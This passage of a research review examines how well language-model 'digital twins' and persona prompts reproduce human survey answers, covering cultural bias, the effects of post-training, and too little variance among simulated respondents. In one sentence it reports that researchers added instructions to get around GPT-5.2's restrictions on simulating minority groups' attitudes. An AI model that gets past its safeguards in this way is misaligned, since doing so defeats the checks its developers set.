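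Correlations can also mislead when researchers calculate them across questions for one person instead of across people for one question. Most people agree more with "I am helpful" than with "I start quarrels". If a twin gives the average answer to every statement, its answers will therefore correlate well with almost any individual's answers, even though they reflect nothing specific to that person.

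This explains an apparent contradiction in Park and colleagues' personality results. They compared each person's scores on five traits, such as openness and neuroticism, with the twin's scores. The demographic twins' scores had a correlation of 0.73 with the real ones, far above any of the Columbia averages. But they were off by 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same error as predicting the sample average for everyone. The twins that used both interviews and surveys did better, with a correlation of 0.86 and an error of 0.47 points.

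### Questions and people that suit twins

Jia and colleagues tested digital twins on a Dutch panel that surveys the same people year after year. They built the twins from answers given before 2023 and had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 predict later answers. They sampled 500 people for each of two tests. One test used answers from one-off surveys to predict answers to the panel's regular questions on subjects such as health, work, religion and politics.

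In this test, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8 per cent of answers with no information about the person, 50.7 per cent with background facts such as age and income, and 53.1 per cent with the best selection of earlier answers. The distribution of answers to each question improved much more, with its distance from the human distribution (where 0 means identical) falling from 0.530 to 0.375 with background facts and to 0.306 with the earlier answers. Twins can therefore make a simulated population more realistic even when they predict individual people's answers poorly.

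Even the more realistic simulated population lacked some of the structure of the real one. Jia and colleagues sorted the real respondents into groups with similar answers, as a market researcher might to find types of customer, then did the same with the twins. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two groupings scored about 0.01 or less in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, and 0.13 in the other.

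The twins did best on questions with few options and questions that most people answered the same way. Some of this success is another instance of the 80 per cent problem, because a twin can predict an answer that nearly everyone gives without any information about the person. The twins did worst on questions that divided people and for respondents with unusual patterns of answers, where information about the individual would be most valuable.

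The twins' accuracy also varies by subject. The Dutch twins came closest to the human distributions on family and household, politics and values, and religion and ethnicity, which tend to be stable or to follow from background facts, and were further off on social integration, leisure and personality. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, found lower correlations for political outcomes and higher ones for cognitive skills, personality and people's dealings with technology. Both results can be true because twins can match the overall distribution of answers without matching the individuals they are modelled on. Correlations in the Columbia studies were also lower where one answer was more socially acceptable, and the twins seemed to favour that answer.

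Twins may represent some groups less well than others. Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Jia and colleagues found no large differences by gender, age or household stage. But raw differences between groups are hard to interpret, because some groups also repeat their own answers less consistently. In Park and colleagues' study, demographic twins were 7.9 points more accurate for the best-predicted political group than for the worst. The gap was 5.2 points for twins that used interviews and surveys, and people's consistency in repeating their own answers varied by the same amount.

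### When more information helps

Twins look better in Park and colleagues' results than in the Columbia results. Twins built from both interviews and surveys agreed with their own person on 73 per cent of answers and with a generic simulation on 64 per cent, whereas Peng and colleagues found that twins agreed more with the generic simulation. The difference may be partly due to Park and colleagues' use of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, which Peng and colleagues did not try. Park and two of the other researchers also cofounded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, although they designed the study and collected the data before doing so.

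The most likely explanation for the different results is that Park and colleagues' questions were closer to the data they already had about each person. They mostly predicted answers to a general survey from other answers to the same survey and from interviews about work, family and politics. The Columbia team asked about subjects such as luxury goods and online privacy, which a personality test gives little information about. Park and colleagues' economic games support this explanation, because the same interviews and model predicted the same people's choices no better than demographics did.

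A longer record adds little once the relevant information is there. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80 per cent of each interview transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary gave 68.7 per cent. Peng and colleagues found that a summary of about 13,000 characters worked about as well as the full record, which was ten times as long. Combining interviews with surveys was more useful, and was about 3 points more accurate than using either alone, because interviews were better for predicting answers about background, work and religion, and surveys were better for predicting attitudes.

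Twins built from richer records also exaggerated experimental effects less, but still exaggerated them substantially. Across five experiments, Park and colleagues' twins overestimated effects by a median factor of 8.2 when built from demographics and 4.9 when built from both interviews and surveys.

Researchers at MIT and elsewhere tested whether a twin can go beyond what a person has already said. Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026) reports that their benchmark, HugAgent, uses interviews with 54 people about healthcare, public surveillance and housing. The best model inferred people's current beliefs with 77.6 per cent accuracy. When the researchers changed the circumstances and asked models to predict the person's new answer, the best score was 68.6 per cent. People matched their own answers 85.7 per cent of the time after two weeks.

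The interviews raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the new scenarios from 39.8 to 63.1 per cent. More rounds of interviewing did not reliably improve accuracy, and Qwen2.5-32B's fell from 61.8 to 59.0 per cent as the rounds increased. On healthcare, GPT-4o was right only 49.4 per cent of the time about whether a person's view would change, but when it predicted a change, it got the direction right 88.9 per cent of the time. This suggests that the interviews showed which considerations mattered to people, but not how strong a consideration had to be to change their minds.

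## How training text and later tuning shape the answers

No digital twin's record covers every question a researcher might ask. Where the record gives no guidance, the model relies on what it learned in training, and a respondent built from a short persona prompt relies on that training for almost every answer. A bias towards some people's answers can enter at several points, from the writing of the training text to the tuning of the finished model.

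### Who wrote the text

People who cannot read, have no internet access or write in a less common language contribute little to a model's training text. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's answers therefore resemble those of WEIRD populations. They asked an OpenAI model, which they identify only as GPT, questions from the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, trust and family. They collected 1,000 answers to each question and compared them with answers from 94,278 people in 65 nations.

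For each nation, Atari and colleagues correlated the model's answers with the average human answers across 262 survey variables. They compared these correlations with an existing measure of cultural distance from the United States, which covered 49 of the nations. The model's answers were less similar to human answers in nations that were more culturally distant (r = −0.70), and cultural distance accounted for about half of the variation in similarity between nations (0.70² = 0.49). The model's answers were most similar to those from the United States and Uruguay, and least similar to those from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

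Like people in WEIRD populations, the model also tended to pair words by category rather than by how the things are used together. Given "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", for example, a person pairing by category would put hair with beard, and one pairing by use would put hair with shampoo. The model's answers were closest to those of people from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

Atari and colleagues consider the training text the most likely cause, but their data can't confirm it. The model's similarity to a nation also rose with income per person (r = 0.85) and with the share of the population online (r = 0.69), and rich, well-connected countries differ from others in many ways. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) gives the explanation some support, although the models it compares differ in more than their training text. Among the five older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched the values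 of WEIRD countries most closely, and BLOOM, a model trained on many languages, matched them least.

The lean persists in newer models. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave twelve models ten survey questions to place them on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. The map's axes run from concern with survival to self-expression and from traditional to secular values. The prompts told the models to answer as, for example, an average or typical human being. The ten models that answered enough questions to be placed, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four Chinese models, all landed in the self-expression half of the map.

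A model's exact position meant much less. Making the prompt friendlier or more combative moved one model by 2.4 units, about as far as some countries are from each other. For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between prompt wordings) / variation between models

The ratio of variation due to the survey method to variation between models exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases, and the researchers conclude that a model's position reflects the survey method at least as much as the training text. This is a good reason to distrust claims that one model is more Swedish than another, but a weaker reason to doubt the Western lean that the models share, because the ratio only measures how well the questions tell models apart. If all twelve models gave the same Western answer, the variation between them would be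 zero and the ratio would be infinite.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, found a similar lean in the advice that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave users in ten countries on dilemmas about topics such as arranged marriage. Two other language models rated how individualist the advice was on a scale from 1 to 5. It scored 0.76 points higher on average than local survey answers would suggest, and 1.85 points higher for Nigeria. Advice and survey answers are hard to put on one scale, so the differences between countries are more informative than the average. Japan was the only country for which the advice was less individualist than the survey answers. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to an outdated stereotype, but Japan also had the most individualist survey answers of the ten, so the same result would have appeared if the models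 had given much the same advice for every country.

### Whether naming the country helps

Researchers who simulate a foreign population usually name the country in the prompt. Chuyao Wang (2026) measured how much this helps in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, using two small open models and 42 questions from the European Social Survey, which covers 30 countries. When the persona gave only gender, age and birth year, Qwen 2.5 7B's country averages were unrelated to the real ones (a median correlation of −0.03). Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52. Further details, such as education, income and politics, did not consistently help.

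The model seems to associate one set of answers with a country's name and apply it to everyone who lives there. It was almost useless for distinguishing between individuals within a country. A simple average of neighbouring countries' survey results came closer to a country's true figures than the models did in any set-up.

Some of the errors came from the answer scale. When the prompt showed the scale only as numbers, the model ranked countries backwards on some questions where a higher number meant less of something. Describing the ends of the scale in words stopped this. Without that second test, a researcher could easily have mistaken the reversed rankings for a cultural bias.

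Larger models may do better, but these two are not the only models with this problem. In *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) simulated life satisfaction in 64 countries. The models were less accurate than traditional statistical methods, and their errors were largest in underrepresented countries.

Even when naming a country improves the answers, it is unclear what the model has learned. Chuyao Wang points out that it could be drawing on what people in the country think or on what others say about them. The two can differ. For example, people's ratings of a country's national character agree with one another but not with the measured personalities of the people who live there.

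### Text about a group, written by outsiders

Writers rarely mention their own race, gender or disability, so text that names a group is often written by people outside it. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, argue that naming a group in a persona prompt therefore tends to produce an outsider's idea of that group. When they asked one model about immigration and had it answer as a person with impaired vision, its answer began, "While I may not be able to visually observe the nuances".

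To test the argument, the researchers collected two sets of human answers for 16 American identities. Members of each group answered as themselves, and outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. In all, 3,200 people took part. Four models from 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B) answered the same questions 100 times for each identity.

Because the answers were free text, Wang and colleagues used six measures to score similarity. For one, they converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then found the member's answer and the outsider's answer most similar to each of the model's answers, and tested which of the two was closer on average. The other measures compare wording, meaning or overall ratings. With four models and six measures, each identity had 24 comparisons per question.

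One question was what it is like to belong to the group in America today. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 23 of 24 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Wang and colleagues suggest that white people rarely mention their own race but other people do mention it, and that other people often discuss non-binary people and people with impaired vision.

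On two political questions, the models' answers were closer to those of outsiders in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people and 27 for people with impaired vision, but only 15 for white people. The effect disappeared in more constrained tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

The six measures all use the same answers, so they are not independent evidence. The results also don't prove that outsiders' text is the cause. A person imagining someone else's life may answer in generalities, and if a model's answers are also general, they will resemble that person's answers whatever text the model was trained on.

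Wang and colleagues replaced the label with a name that is distinctive of a group, such as "Darnell Pierre" instead of "a Black man". Authors' names often accompany their writing, so a name may be a better guide than a label to text by members of the group. For Black men and women, names usually brought the answers closer to those of real members, but a gap remained. Names helped less for white people, and no name indicates that someone has impaired vision. Wang and colleagues also raised the temperature to make the answers more varied, but GPT-4 began to produce nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

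When researchers only want a wide range of ideas, for example to find possible problems with a new app, they may not need to name a group. Random personas with details such as pets and favourite meals produced at least as much variety as race, gender or age did.

Stereotypes also appear when a model invents the respondents. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models 826 completed personality questionnaires and asked them to describe a person who matched each one. GPT-4o made 99 per cent of these people white, 85 per cent agnostic and only 0.1 per cent politically conservative. When the team changed the questionnaires to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait associated with hostility and disregard for convention, the share of non-binary people rose from 29 to 89 per cent. A company that let GPT-4o invent a panel of customers would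 start with a badly skewed sample.

### What people say and what they do

Even a model trained on text from everyone would learn mainly from what people choose to say. People tend to give answers that make them look good, which psychologists call social desirability bias. Suppose 60 per cent of adults vote in an election but 75 per cent tell an interviewer that they did. A simulator that gives 75 per cent predicts the survey result correctly but overestimates turnout, and one that gives 90 per cent overestimates both.

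Some evidence suggests that models go further than people do, as Peng and colleagues' digital twins seemed to. Amidei and colleagues also describe a study in which Salecha and colleagues gave personality questionnaires to models from several families. Once a model could infer from the questions that it was taking a personality test, its answers shifted towards the desirable end of each trait. A simulated respondent's personality may therefore depend on how many questions the researcher includes in one prompt.

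The gap between what people write and what they do may also explain why the simulated people in Li and Ji's climate study acted on their beliefs so consistently. People who write about their beliefs may describe acting on them more often than failing to.

### Familiar questions and new ones

A model's training text stops at some date and covers some questions far more thoroughly than others. It may include thousands of polls on whether Americans approve of their president, just as it may include the results of a famous experiment. Verasight, an American survey company, published several tests in 2026 that help show how much this matters. The company sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome, but its reports describe the methods in some detail.

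*Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, January 2026) compared the answers of 2,000 real respondents with those GPT-5.2 gave for personas built from their demographics and politics. Over 52 questions, the model's percentage for each answer was off by 14.5 points on average. The average error was 12.1 points for politics and 23.4 for health care. The researchers left out questions that let people tick several answers because the model did so badly on them. The model never chose 24 of the 77 options on those questions, including one that 40 per cent of people had ticked.

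In their June report, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) tried to build the best synthetic poll they could. They took 1,000 adults from census records and used about 15,000 earlier interviews to predict each person's party, ideology, past vote and other attitudes. GPT-5.4 then estimated how likely each person was to give each possible answer to 16 questions.

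The simulated poll was off by only 1.8 points on which party people would support for Congress and 2.1 points on approval of Donald Trump. A real poll of 1,000 people would have errors of about that size. The average error over all 16 questions was 6.6 points. The largest was 12.8 points, on whether people had heard about recent events in Venezuela, which happened after the model's training text ended. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 should cut random sampling error by about two thirds, but the total error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

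Besides heavy polling, the good results may reflect how well political allegiance predicts the answers. Party, ideology and past vote account for more than 95 per cent of the variation in presidential approval and congressional vote, according to Morris and colleagues, and the prompt supplied all three. In the January test, one of the most accurate predictions, with an error of 3.8 points, was about interest in visiting an imaginary "Trump Land" theme park. The training text probably included few polls about that. The worst errors, of around 30 points, were on questions where party is a weak predictor, such as whether people had received inadequate medical care. A researcher deciding whether to trust a synthetic poll should therefore consider how closely the answer follows party lines as well as how often pollsters have asked the question.

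The errors were larger within parties than in the national figures. The June poll was off by 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans because it made both groups too evenly split. GPT-5.4 may not be the only cause. The researchers predicted party and past vote with separate statistical models, which could have created too many Democrats who voted for Trump.

In November, Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reported a test whose answers could not have been in any model's training text. Five weeks before the election, the team used GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model, to forecast the margin between the two parties in 14 Senate races. They later compared the forecasts, and polling averages from the same day as the forecasts, with preliminary election results.

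| | Synthetic forecasts | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

Much of the difference in typical error between the synthetic forecasts and the polls comes from the lean. The square of the typical error is the square of the lean plus the square of the remaining error. Without the lean, the synthetic forecasts would have had a typical error of √(8.3² − 5.7²), or about 6.0 points, and the polls √(6.4² − 3.8²), or about 5.1. With only 14 races, the remaining gap of about 0.9 points could be due to chance.

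The result is still discouraging for synthetic polling, because elections suit the method unusually well. Journalists write about them constantly, and most votes follow party lines. The synthetic voters were least accurate for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024, whose behavior is hardest to predict from party and past vote.

### What post-training changes

Developers post-train models to be good assistants rather than realistic research participants, and the most visible effect is that models refuse some requests. Nguyen and Ahmad found that Llama 3.1 8B would not say how justifiable homosexuality or abortion is, however they worded the prompt. Morris and Leff had to add instructions to get around GPT-5.2's restrictions on generating the attitudes of minority groups.

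Post-training can also change which opinions a model expresses. Santurkar and colleagues found early evidence of this in 2023, when they compared models' answers to Pew's questions with those of different groups of Americans. The base models answered most like people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while models tuned on human feedback answered most like liberal, educated and wealthy people. Developers have since replaced all these models, but the finding suggests that a model's opinions depend on the people who rate its answers as well as those who write its training text.

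The broadest evidence on behaviour comes from *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), written by several of Centaur's developers and many new collaborators. The paper introduced Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101 with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people, more kinds of experiment, and more studies of children and of different cultures. The researchers used the dataset to compare base models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families with post-trained versions of the same models, scoring each by the negative log-likelihood of people's responses.

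The base model predicted people better than its post-trained counterpart in almost every comparison. The average loss from post-training was small, with a standardised difference of 0.11 for models tuned to follow instructions, 0.14 for those trained to reason and 0.07 for those adapted to process images. These figures may understate the loss in ordinary use, because the researchers presented the experiments as plain text and the instruction-tuned models did worse when the prompt used their normal chat format.

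A post-trained model might score worse only because it is too confident. Suppose 60 per cent of people choose A and 40 per cent choose B. A model that gives A a probability of 0.60 has an average negative log-likelihood of 0.67, while one that gives A 0.95 has a worse average of 1.23. Both models give A the higher probability, so both predict the choice correctly 60 per cent of the time. Overconfidence alone would therefore not reduce this accuracy. Binz and colleagues found that post-training did reduce it, so post-training must also change which response the model gives the highest probability.

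The loss was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Base models learn to predict human language, including people's mistakes, whereas training a model to reason rewards correct answers. Binz and colleagues suggest that this reasoning training overwrites what the base model had learned about human errors. They also cite studies in which human-like reasoning biases appeared in early language models and then faded in more heavily tuned ones.

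The gap has grown in the Qwen family, where the researchers could compare four generations. For instruction-tuned models, the standardised difference was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models also improved at predicting people over these generations. A newer chatbot may therefore still simulate people better than an older one, but it loses more of what its base model could do. Outside researchers can't measure this loss in most commercial models, because the developers release only the post-trained versions.

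Binz and colleagues also tested persona prompts on Psych-201 by adding facts such as a participant's age, nationality and clinical diagnosis. These facts made almost no difference to predictions of that person's responses, with standardised differences between −0.02 and 0.02. The prompts already included the person's earlier choices in the experiment, which may have made the extra facts redundant. The result is therefore weaker evidence about surveys in which the model is given only a persona.

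Further training can also make a model more human-like if that is its purpose. Centaur predicted responses in new Psych-201 tasks better than its base model did, with a standardised difference of 0.28, twice the average loss from training a model to reason. Oh and Gobet built their smaller versions of Centaur from base models, and cite the harm done by ordinary post-training as a reason.

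## How much simulated answers vary, compared with human ones

Skewed training text and post-training can move a simulated population's average answer away from the human average. Simulated people also tend to agree with one another too much, which can happen even when the average is right. Comparing total variation doesn't always reveal this problem, because a model's answers can vary too little within each group of people and too much between groups.

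### Disagreement inside groups and between them

Statisticians usually measure variation by the variance, which is the average squared distance of the answers from their mean. When respondents belong to groups, such as political parties, the variance splits into two parts:

total variance = within-group variance + between-group variance

Within-group variance measures how much people in the same group differ from one another, averaged over the groups. Between-group variance measures how much the groups' averages differ from the overall average.

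Suppose two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other say yes. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the variance within a group is p(1 − p), where p is the share who say yes. That gives 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for both groups. Their averages, 0.6 and 0.4, are each 0.1 from the overall average of 0.5, so the variance between the groups is 0.1² = 0.01. The variance within the groups is therefore 96 per cent of the total of 0.25.

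Now suppose a model gives everyone the most common answer in their group, so that everyone in the first group says yes and everyone in the second says no. Overall support is still 50 per cent and the total variance is still 0.25, so a researcher who checked only those two figures would find nothing wrong. But the model has removed all disagreement within the groups and widened the gap between them from 20 points to 100.

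Giving every simulated respondent their group's most common answer can also erase a real difference between two groups. If 70 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other are in favour, every simulated respondent in both groups says yes.

| Source of answers | In favour, group 1 | In favour, group 2 | Variance within groups | Variance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, first question | 60% | 40% | 0.24 | 0.01 |
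| Model giving commonest answers | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.25 |
| People, second question | 70% | 60% | 0.225 | 0.0025 |
| Model giving commonest answers | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Few models are as extreme as this, but researchers have found milder forms of both errors.

### The first reports of missing variation

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) asked simulated participants to estimate quantities such as the melting point of a metal. Real people's guesses vary widely, but their errors partly cancel, so the median guess is often close to the truth. With some models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, most simulated participants gave the exact answer, which the researchers called a hyper-accuracy distortion. Because so few of these participants make errors, such simulations can't be used to study how errors cancel in a crowd.

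Park, Schoenegger and Zhu could not analyse six of their 14 studies because GPT-3.5 gave the same response in nearly every run, even to questions with no right answer, such as those about politics, economic preferences and moral philosophy. They called this the "correct answer" effect. In one study, GPT-3.5 identified as conservative in 99.6 per cent of runs, but as liberal in 99.3 per cent when they reversed the order of the options. Its near-unanimous answers were therefore not evidence that it had a stable view.

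In the best-known early test on survey data, *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) prompted ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo to answer as personas based on real respondents to the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies. Each persona rated its feelings towards social and political groups. The average ratings were close to the human ones, but individual ratings varied far less between personas than between real respondents. Regression coefficients, which estimate how much a rating changes with a characteristic such as ideology, often differed significantly from those in the human data. Political scientists usually run such surveys to estimate these relationships, so matching the averages is not enough. The same prompt also gave different results over a three-month period.

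Developers have replaced all of these models, but later ones have shown similar faults. Rare answers are especially likely to disappear. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) describes a test by the survey company Verasight in which about 3 per cent of people answered "don't know", but even the best model almost never did.

### Why simulated people agree too much

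In a real sample, each answer comes from a person with a different history, and even one person's answer can change from day to day, depending on what comes to mind when the interviewer asks. In a simulated sample, one model produces all the answers, which can differ only because the persona prompts differ or because the software drew different tokens at random. Errors in what the model has learned also affect the whole sample, whereas some of the errors real respondents make cancel out.

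Personas leave out most of what makes people's answers differ. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) used the European Social Survey and found that their persona attributes, which included background facts and answers to a questionnaire on personal values, accounted for only 19 per cent of the variance in people's answers to 15 attitude questions. The other 81 per cent came from things the persona did not mention and from inconsistency in people's answers.

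A realistic simulator would have to supply that missing variation by answering as if it were a person picked at random from everyone who fits the profile. Suchecki and Florès argue that models behave more like a judge who reads the profile and estimates what such a person would typically say. If 60 per cent of the people who fit a profile say yes, the judge's best guess for each of them is yes, and the combined guesses describe a group in which nobody says no.

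Preference tuning, the part of post-training that uses people's ratings of answers, is a third likely cause. In the standard mathematical description of this training, the ideal result is

new probability ∝ original probability × e^(r/β)

where ∝ means "in proportion to", r is the answer's predicted score from raters, and β sets how closely the tuned model must stay to the original. Suppose the original model splits 60 to 40 between two answers, and raters score the first answer one unit higher. With β at 0.5, the odds rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × e² ≈ 11, which is a probability of 92 per cent. With β at 0.25 it is 99 per cent. A mild preference among raters can therefore become near-unanimity among simulated respondents. If the raters score the two answers equally, the split stays at 60 to 40.

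Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that tuning on human feedback made models' output significantly less diverse than training on example answers did. Suchecki and Florès cite this result and point out that it makes preference tuning a plausible cause of the narrow range of answers in silicon samples, but is not proof. To settle the question, researchers would need to give the same survey to the same model before and after preference tuning, which developers of commercial models rarely make possible.

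### How strongly the persona determines the answer

Suchecki and Florès built 14,000 personas, each based on one real respondent, with 500 from each of 28 countries. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered the 15 attitude questions as each persona. Because each persona had the same attributes as a real respondent, the researchers could compare how much of the variance those attributes explained in the human and simulated answers.

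In the table, people with the same persona form a group, so the first two columns show between-group and within-group variance. All figures are fractions of the total human variance. Suchecki and Florès report the first column directly. The other two columns follow from their finding that the persona accounted for 69.5 per cent of the variance in Gemini's own answers and 73.1 per cent in GPT-5-mini's.

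| Source of answers | Explained by the persona | Left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.64 |

Gemini's total variance is close to the human figure, but the persona explains more than three times as much variance as it does for people, and the remaining variance is only a third of the human amount. In GPT-5-mini's answers, the effect of the persona is less exaggerated, but total variance is further below the human figure. A single measure of spread would miss Gemini's errors and hide this difference between the two models.

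Some of the variance in human answers may be random noise from careless answering, which no persona could explain. Even if half of the variance were noise, the persona would explain only 0.192 / 0.5, or 38 per cent, of the rest, about half the share it explains for the models. Suchecki and Florès tried a range of assumptions up to this level of noise, and the gap remained.

The simulated answers were also closer than real people's answers to what is typical for a profile. The researchers estimated the average human answer for each profile and correlated it with the answers the models and the people gave. The correlation was 0.59 for Gemini, 0.55 for GPT-5-mini and 0.44 for the people. The models' answers correlated less with those of the person behind each persona, at only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. A simulator that always gave the average human answer for the profile would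 have scored 0.44 on that test, so the models lost individual detail and also misjudged what was typical.

Some of that misjudgement arose because the models relied on too few attributes. Personal values accounted for about a third of the predictable variation in people's answers, but more than half in Gemini's and about 70 per cent in GPT-5-mini's. The attribute closest in meaning to the question tended to have the most influence. When Suchecki and Florès removed only that most influential attribute from the prompt, the second most influential took its place for 13 of the 15 questions. A simulated person who values tradition may therefore give a traditional answer to every question that seems related to tradition, while a real person would answer some of them for other reasons.

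This makes whole sets of answers too orderly as well. The researchers measured the number of effectively independent ways in which respondents differed, using the participation ratio:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + … + λ₁₅)² / (λ₁² + … + λ₁₅²)

The λs are the amounts of variation along 15 uncorrelated dimensions, each a weighted combination of the answers. The ratio is 15 if the variation is spread equally across the dimensions and 1 if it is all in one. It was 9.7 for people, 5.0 for Gemini and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini. The models' lower ratios mean that if you know a few of a simulated person's opinions, you can guess the rest much more easily than you could for a real person.

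Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), whose work Suchecki and Florès summarise, looked for real people whom simulated samples fail to represent. For each human respondent on two American surveys, they found the simulated respondent whose full set of answers was most similar. All six models they tested left some people without a close match. The models covered fewer of the real people than a baseline that drew each answer separately from the human percentages, even though that baseline produces implausible people because it ignores connections between answers.

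### Gaps between groups that are too large or too small

Smith reported that Pew's synthetic surveys exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal, even though they used digital twins. A model that gives each group's most common answer would produce both errors. It would exaggerate the gap between groups when their most common answers differ and produce near-unanimity when those answers are the same.

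Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, measured the exaggeration on ten questions from the General Social Survey in the United States and 16 from the World Values Survey in 63 countries. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B demographic facts about real respondents, such as age, sex and education, plus political views for the Americans, and had the models answer as those people. The models simulated about 100 respondents per question, but the human percentages came from the full surveys, so small human samples cannot explain the gaps.

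Demographics explained far more of the variation in the models' answers than in real people's. Among real Americans, political views accounted for about 1.5 per cent of the variation in confidence in banks, compared with roughly 67 per cent in the simulated answers. The exaggeration appeared for nearly every combination of question and group, and the larger models were at least as bad as the 8-billion-parameter one.

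The share of variation explained by group membership rises when people within each group agree more, even if the gap between the groups stays the same. Suppose two equal groups average 3.2 and 2.8 on a five-point scale, which gives a between-group variance of 0.04. If the variance within groups is 1, group membership explains 0.04 / 1.04, or about 4 per cent, of the total. If a model keeps both averages but cuts the variance within groups to 0.04, the share rises to 50 per cent. Part of the increase from 1.5 to 67 per cent may therefore reflect less disagreement within groups rather than a wider gap between them.

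Chen and colleagues also measured the gaps directly and found them two to four times too large. To test the effect on decisions, they used the simulated answers to choose which demographic segment to target. The choice was wrong in half of the American cases and in most of the cross-cultural ones. In up to 41 per cent of the cross-cultural cases, the simulated answers showed a split between segments that does not exist among real people, which could lead a company to design a product around it.

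Chen and colleagues compared the models' accuracy on individual answers with that of a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. The best models only tied with the table on the American questions, and all four were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than it on the cross-cultural questions. Models that always gave each group's most common answer would have matched the table, so these models must also have been wrong about what that answer was.

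Simulated answers varied less than human ones in *Synthetic Users vs. Human Respondents* (October 2026), a study by Nielsen Norman Group, which researches how people use technology. The company had asked 604 technology and design professionals which field best describes the work of turning insights about people's needs into recommendations for products. In February 2026, it put the same question to 120 respondents generated by the commercial platform Synthetic Users. About 70 per cent of the people used a term related to UX (user experience), compared with 84 per cent of the simulated respondents. Both samples supported the company's practical conclusion that UX is the dominant name for this work.

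The differences between professions largely disappeared in the simulated answers. Among product managers, 44 per cent of the real respondents used a UX term, compared with 93 per cent of the simulated ones, according to Pipeline Mag's *Synthetic Users Match the Headline and Get the Segments Wrong* (2026), an AI-written article that quotes the study. The article also reports that the simulated respondents used about a dozen labels, while the real ones used more than 50.

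The comparison of labels exaggerates the loss somewhat, because a group of 604 will produce more rare answers than a group of 120. A label that only one of the 604 people used would have about a 20 per cent chance of appearing in a random 120 of them. The platform also conducts interviews instead of surveys, so its respondents gave longer answers. Nielsen Norman Group counted every field an answer mentioned, so longer answers had more chances to be counted as mentioning UX. The platform also sometimes reworded the question. None of this easily explains a gap as large as the one among product managers.

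In Verasight's test on the 2026 Senate elections, GPT-6-sol also understated the gaps between demographic groups. It usually got their direction right, and its subgroup estimates had a correlation of 0.79 with those of the CNN Voter Poll. Morris and colleagues found a similar pattern in Verasight's June poll, where GPT-5.4's estimates for every party group were closer to an even split than the human answers were.

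The type of question probably explains some of the disagreement between these studies. When respondents can name any field, the same label can be the most common answer in every profession, even if fewer than half the people in some professions give it. Real product managers, for example, may well have named UX more often than any other field. A model that always gives the most common answer would then remove the difference between professions. On attitude questions with a few fixed options, the most common answer is more likely to vary between groups, so such a model would exaggerate the differences between them.

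The size of the gap between groups also depends on how researchers extract the answers. Verasight recorded the probability that the model gave to each vote. If a model gives everyone in one group a 60 per cent chance of saying yes and everyone in the other a 40 per cent chance, averaging the probabilities preserves the 20-point gap. Recording only the more likely answer widens it to 100 points. Averaging can still understate the gap if the model spreads a group's probabilities too evenly across the options, as GPT-5.4 seems to have done.

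These explanations are tentative because no study has varied the question type and the extraction method while holding everything else constant. Suchecki and Florès found that models could exaggerate or understate the differences between personas even within one survey, so a researcher can't correct a silicon sample by shrinking every difference by the same factor. Wang and colleagues found that models understate the variety among people who share an identity, which is compatible with exaggerating the differences between groups.

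### What missing variation costs a study

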